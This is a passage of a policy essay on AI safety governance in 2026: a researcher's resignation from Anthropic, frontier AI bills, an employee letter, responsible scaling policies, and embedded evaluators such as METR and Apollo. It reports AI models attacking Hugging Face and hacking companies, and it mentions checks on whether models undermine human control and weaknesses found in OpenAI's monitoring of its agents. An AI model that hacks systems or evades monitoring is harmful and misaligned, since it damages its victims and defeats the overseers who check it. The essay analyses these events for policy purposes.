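Cruz objected, although he had called the risk frightening three weeks earlier. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and wanted independent judges to have a role, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. The heads of the leading AI companies were at the White House that day to sign the accord on policing themselves. Warner promised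 to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

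Three months is a short time for Congress. It took almost a year after Hiroshima to create the civilian commission the atomic scientists wanted, even though the public then had a far plainer demonstration of the danger.

Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's City Council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, while the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A council would probably not have invited a researcher with four months at Anthropic if he had still worked there.

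### The people who stayed

Evan Hubinger's reply probably strengthened Coxon's warning as much as the resignation did. He agreed that AI could kill everyone, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger leads the work he was describing, and he published the reply while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers had only methods that "nudge" AI towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, who later moved to METR, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

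Coxon gave up money to say something his former employer could have dismissed as a newcomer's view. Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing comparable, but they knew much more about Anthropic's safety work. Leike's and Sharma's warnings had no such prominent support from inside and reached far fewer people, although Lichtenberg's point about timing would also explain the difference.

The largest protest by people who stayed was the 28 July letter "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories asked for tools to slow automated AI research but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the AI policy advocate Peter Wildeford said that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

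That caution made the letter easy to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Leike signed as an Anthropic employee. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter's writers had won this support by understating the danger. He objected to the opening, which said that a much better future was possible but "not guaranteed", when some experts think AI is more likely than not to destroy civilisation.

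A saved copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 1,134 people had signed on the first day. Almost a quarter of them (267) signed anonymously, even though some of their bosses had signed. By one count in Mowshowitz's post, which took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

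The letter had some visible effects. A week later, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, supported it and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, Amodei gave his own goal the letter's title and linked to its website. He had signed the letter himself, so employees may not have changed his mind, but they had shown him and his rivals that many scarce and expensive staff would support a slower pace.

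On 30 September Kokotajlo told senators that the companies "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". He suggested checking whether they ever do by looking at how much of their computing power goes to AI research and development. He said recent estimates put that share at about half for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wanted it cut to something like 10 percent. The signatories asked for much less than this, only tools that might be useful later.

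### How much did the resignation cause?

Most of what happened in September had causes older than Coxon's posts. Nolan links the employees' letter to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Axios reported that Altman was talking about the need to slow down by the end of July. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters late that month that he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while". On 3 September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) described reports of AI agents hacking companies as a "warning shot". On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

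Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation, but he cited faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. He may have left Coxon out to avoid appearing to give way to a former employee. The next day he told CNN, according to paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Still, he had probably started a three-step plan for the whole industry before 8 September. Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared and how many people read it.

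Legislators also gave other reasons for acting. A week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill to assess AI systems. In their letter, quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they said attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the danger. Solender writes that the warnings had revived several existing proposals, including Trahan's.

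Coxon's posts can't have influenced the passage of California's laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The governor signed the laws on 9 September, the day after the posts, but the legislature had finished its session in August.

Coxon does deserve some credit for the speed and breadth of the reaction. The Hugging Face attack had been public for about seven weeks, and more than 1,200 employees had signed a letter, but neither had led dozens of members of Congress to demand action within two days, as Coxon did. The incidents gave legislators a reason to act, and he prompted them to do it when they did. The bills that existed in December would probably have existed without him, perhaps with fewer supporters.

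Coxon's influence over rules has therefore been small so far, but he gave up hardly any by resigning. He had no authority over Anthropic's policies, and if he had stayed he would have been one of more than 5,000 employees. He probably gained a little influence by leaving, which makes R(build) − R(refuse) slightly negative for him in the earlier notation. Hubinger runs a research team and his views carry weight partly because of his job, so he could lose much more influence by resigning.

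### Whether a critic has to build first

Coxon gained much of his credibility from work he now thinks nobody should be doing so fast. He could report what executives said in private because he had worked with their staff, and he could give up Anthropic shares because Anthropic had hired him. A student who never applied to either company might have made a similar sacrifice, but she could not have reported what executives said in private.

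If credibility always worked this way, people who want to refuse from the start would have to help build dangerous AI before anyone listened to them. Joining with a plan to resign wouldn't solve the problem, because the researcher would speed up the work in the meantime, and people would trust her resignation less if they learned she had planned it. Most who tried would also get little attention. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable safety resignations or group statements from frontier companies since 2023, and only one reached an audience of that size.

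But critics have won attention without having built the technology they warned about. The best-known scientific protest against nuclear weapons is the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which led to the Pugwash conferences. Of its eleven signatories, only Rotblat had worked at Los Alamos. Most of the others were Nobel laureates in science, and Bertrand Russell was a world-famous philosopher. They could explain what hydrogen bombs would do without having made one. Soares and Yudkowsky have likewise warned about superhuman AI for years without training a frontier model, and their book was widely read.

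Outsiders don't know what happens inside the companies, and people who leave gradually lose that knowledge too. By September 2026 Kokotajlo had been away from OpenAI for more than two years. When he told senators how much its researchers now relied on AI, he quoted Dan Selsam, who still worked there. He also complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed METR just six days on its premises. To stay well informed, a former employee needs colleagues who are willing to talk or evaluators with the right to investigate.

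### Who is left inside

Each departure also removes a worried person from a company that will keep building AI. Hirschman feared that an organisation loses its best critics first, and this fits OpenAI fairly well. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by early 2021, and Leike and Sutskever left in 2024. Coxon, who worked at both companies, thought that Anthropic's staff took the danger more seriously than OpenAI's, and the share of staff who signed the July letter was three times as high at Anthropic. That share is weak evidence because Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which may have encouraged his employees to sign. People who worry about AI may also have chosen to work at Anthropic in the first place.

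OpenAI still had people who spoke up, but they lacked the power to stop a release. *The New York Times* revealed in September that some employees had warned about testing and had been ignored. Leike could not get the computing power he wanted even as a team leader, so his staying might have made little difference, though it could have given the later warnings a more senior supporter.

The effect of leaving also depends on where the researcher goes next. If the main danger comes from the least careful company, moving cautious people from OpenAI to Anthropic could make the world less safe, even if they all do better work there. If the main problem is a lack of good safety research that any company could use, the move probably helps, because Anthropic publishes many of its methods.

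A company probably loses less caution when someone leaves pretraining than when someone leaves a safety team, since it also loses a person who was making its models more capable. It still loses some, because executives may take worries more seriously when they come from the engineers who train the models. If Anthropic starts to cut corners, as Coxon expects, he will no longer be there to see it.

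## How evaluators, scientists and campaigners gain a say without building

METR, which Joe Benton joined after leaving Anthropic, tests models built by others and has never trained a frontier model itself. It did as much as any company to create the industry's best-known safety norm.

### Who thought of responsible scaling

In 2023 METR was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. On 19 September of that year, Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy (RSP), which tied further scaling to tests and safeguards. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) provided a general template for such policies.

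Anthropic published on responsible scaling policies (RSPs) before ARC Evals did, but its announcement acknowledged that ARC Evals had originated the framework. ARC Evals said it had been consulting several parties about these policies, and it credited Christiano with much of their content and design. A LessWrong reference entry by elifland (2023), *Responsible Scaling Policies*, also describes RSPs as an ARC Evals proposal and says Anthropic had implemented a version of it. Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, used ARC's definition to defend RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* in October 2023.

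People who built no frontier models proposed the norm. Anthropic worked out a detailed version and showed that a company would adopt it. Without a developer willing to go first, the proposal might never have been put into practice.

The evaluators' version also contained the best-known loophole. METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic added a similar clause a year later.

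ARC Evals built no models, but its people had personal ties to companies that did. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, had both worked at OpenAI. The post also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, for help with its framing. These people knew what a company might accept, and companies might not have listened to a stranger with the same idea.

ARC Evals did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. Its post on responsible scaling policies (RSPs) describes them as a first step that could give regulators tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire. A month after publishing the post, ARC Evals revised the wording because readers feared it was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

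### Evaluators inside the companies

In the September 2026 pledge that Altman matched, Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

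That arrangement fits awkwardly with the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026. Under these criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year and could survive losing this contract, but it still has a business relationship to protect.

The October update also announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Anthropic had the right to block all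 or cut any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's reasoning, though it cut nothing.

METR used its deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, until 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. They estimated that progress had nearly doubled in speed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

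Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that split. Knowing it would help outsiders judge whether the company was as cautious as it claimed.

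METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could hardly have made that case without access to the company's private data.

OpenAI started later and offered less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company investigating whether its models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

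Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. The terms, set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, leave most of the control with OpenAI, which approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most dangerous ones. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

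Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

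In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an inspector, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He still welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit anyone.

### Whether evaluators can stop anything

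None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt a training run or block a release. The closest they come is that Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the authority to hold back a model. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, will presumably read them.

Evaluators can also persuade a company to fix what they find. METR's *Updates* page describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. The company wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The evaluators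 helped to change OpenAI's practice, though the company's embarrassing accidents that summer may also have contributed.

The main objection to this kind of influence is that a company can take it away. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

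METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which weakens the criticism about staff but not the one about independence. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Karpf had predicted that evaluators would be tempted to move to the company. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Access can disappear quickly, as Britain's institute had already found when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it the model first.

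The evaluator Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

### Making access compulsory

A law could require companies to admit evaluators they did not choose. California took a step in that direction on 9 September 2026, when the governor signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. According to Lau and colleagues, these set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced Senate Bill 813 in 2025, he wanted to let developers seek certification voluntarily and gain some protection from lawsuits in return.

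Certification can help settle who is competent and independent enough to evaluate a developer, which matters when the developer can otherwise appoint one of its own large customers. But certifying evaluators does not by itself require developers to give them access. An earlier draft of California's Senate Bill 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

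The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can do this if a company's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk. It can then order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Evaluators appointed this way don't need the company's goodwill, although the Commission has to be willing to use its powers. METR, an outside evaluator, already gives the EU's AI Office technical assistance.

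The draft SAFE AI Act and the federal law Amodei has proposed would also replace consent with a legal duty. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

Compulsory access would still often leave evaluators without agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is getting ahead of the science, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. AI evaluators often have no equivalent of the legal minimum that bank examiners use to check a bank's capital. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that more people can help develop standards. On that view, a law that admitted inspectors but let companies keep the evidence secret would be only a partial solution.

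Compulsory inspection might also make companies less forthcoming, since employees may speak more freely to an outsider their employer has invited than to an inspector who can have the company fined. That is a reason to pair inspectors' right of entry with protection for employees who talk to them.

### Scientific panels

The AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across Europe. The Commission may then investigate, and it has the power to punish developers, which the panel lacks.

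The better-known international panels have no such power. The *International AI Safety Report* began at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and around thirty countries nominate members of the report's advisory panel. The report summarises evidence about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but deliberately recommends no policies. No government or company has to respond to it, and *Time* reported that the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition.

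Bengio's report can still influence the people who draft laws. After vetoing Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, California's governor appointed a group of scholars to advise on frontier AI. The group drew on Bengio's report when writing its own, and the legislature cited the group in its findings for Senate Bill 53. Bengio's panel was one of many influences on that law, and an indirect one, but none of these scientists needed to build a frontier model to contribute.

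The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a broader membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and produce an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but must not recommend specific policies. They do not cover military AI. They cannot inspect a company, demand data or set a standard, and no binding rule appears to rely on their work yet.

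Climate policy shows how that could change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cannot order any country to cut emissions, but its scientists have authority over how emissions are counted because the Paris Agreement requires governments to use methods the panel has accepted. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on limits for AI, they would need common ways to measure what a model can do, and either of the AI panels could help supply them. American opposition makes that harder, particularly for the UN panel.

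### Campaigns for a halt

People who campaign for a halt don't need access to AI companies, so no company can silence them by withdrawing it. But they need governments to act, and so far no government has adopted their main demand.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

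The statement was harder to ignore than the 2023 letter's request for a six-month pause, because its supporters came from both the American left and right and it set conditions for lifting the ban. But it was not binding, and the leading companies kept building. It also left open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and how governments would recognise superintelligence before somebody had built it.

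Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took up a similar demand after Coxon's resignation. Solender reports that Sanders announced they would soon introduce a bill "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether". The bill is not among the three major proposals that the newsletter Transformer described on 4 December, and Congress has not passed such a ban. The closest of the three, the SAFE AI Act, could slow development without stopping it.

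A campaign can fail to win a ban and still make a weaker rule easier to pass. In the 1980s, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donors had given more money to moderate American civil rights groups as radical groups became more prominent. He called this a radical flank effect. Calls to ban superintelligence may likewise make audits or a limit on the pace of AI development look moderate. Amodei's move towards a slower pace is poor evidence of this effect, because he gave other reasons for it.

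But politicians who associate safety with a total ban may resist milder rules too. In September the legislators who wanted urgent action were already divided. Solender reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, insisted that "we need AI to flourish". Many Democrats spoke of taking up regulation in 2027 if they won a majority in either chamber.
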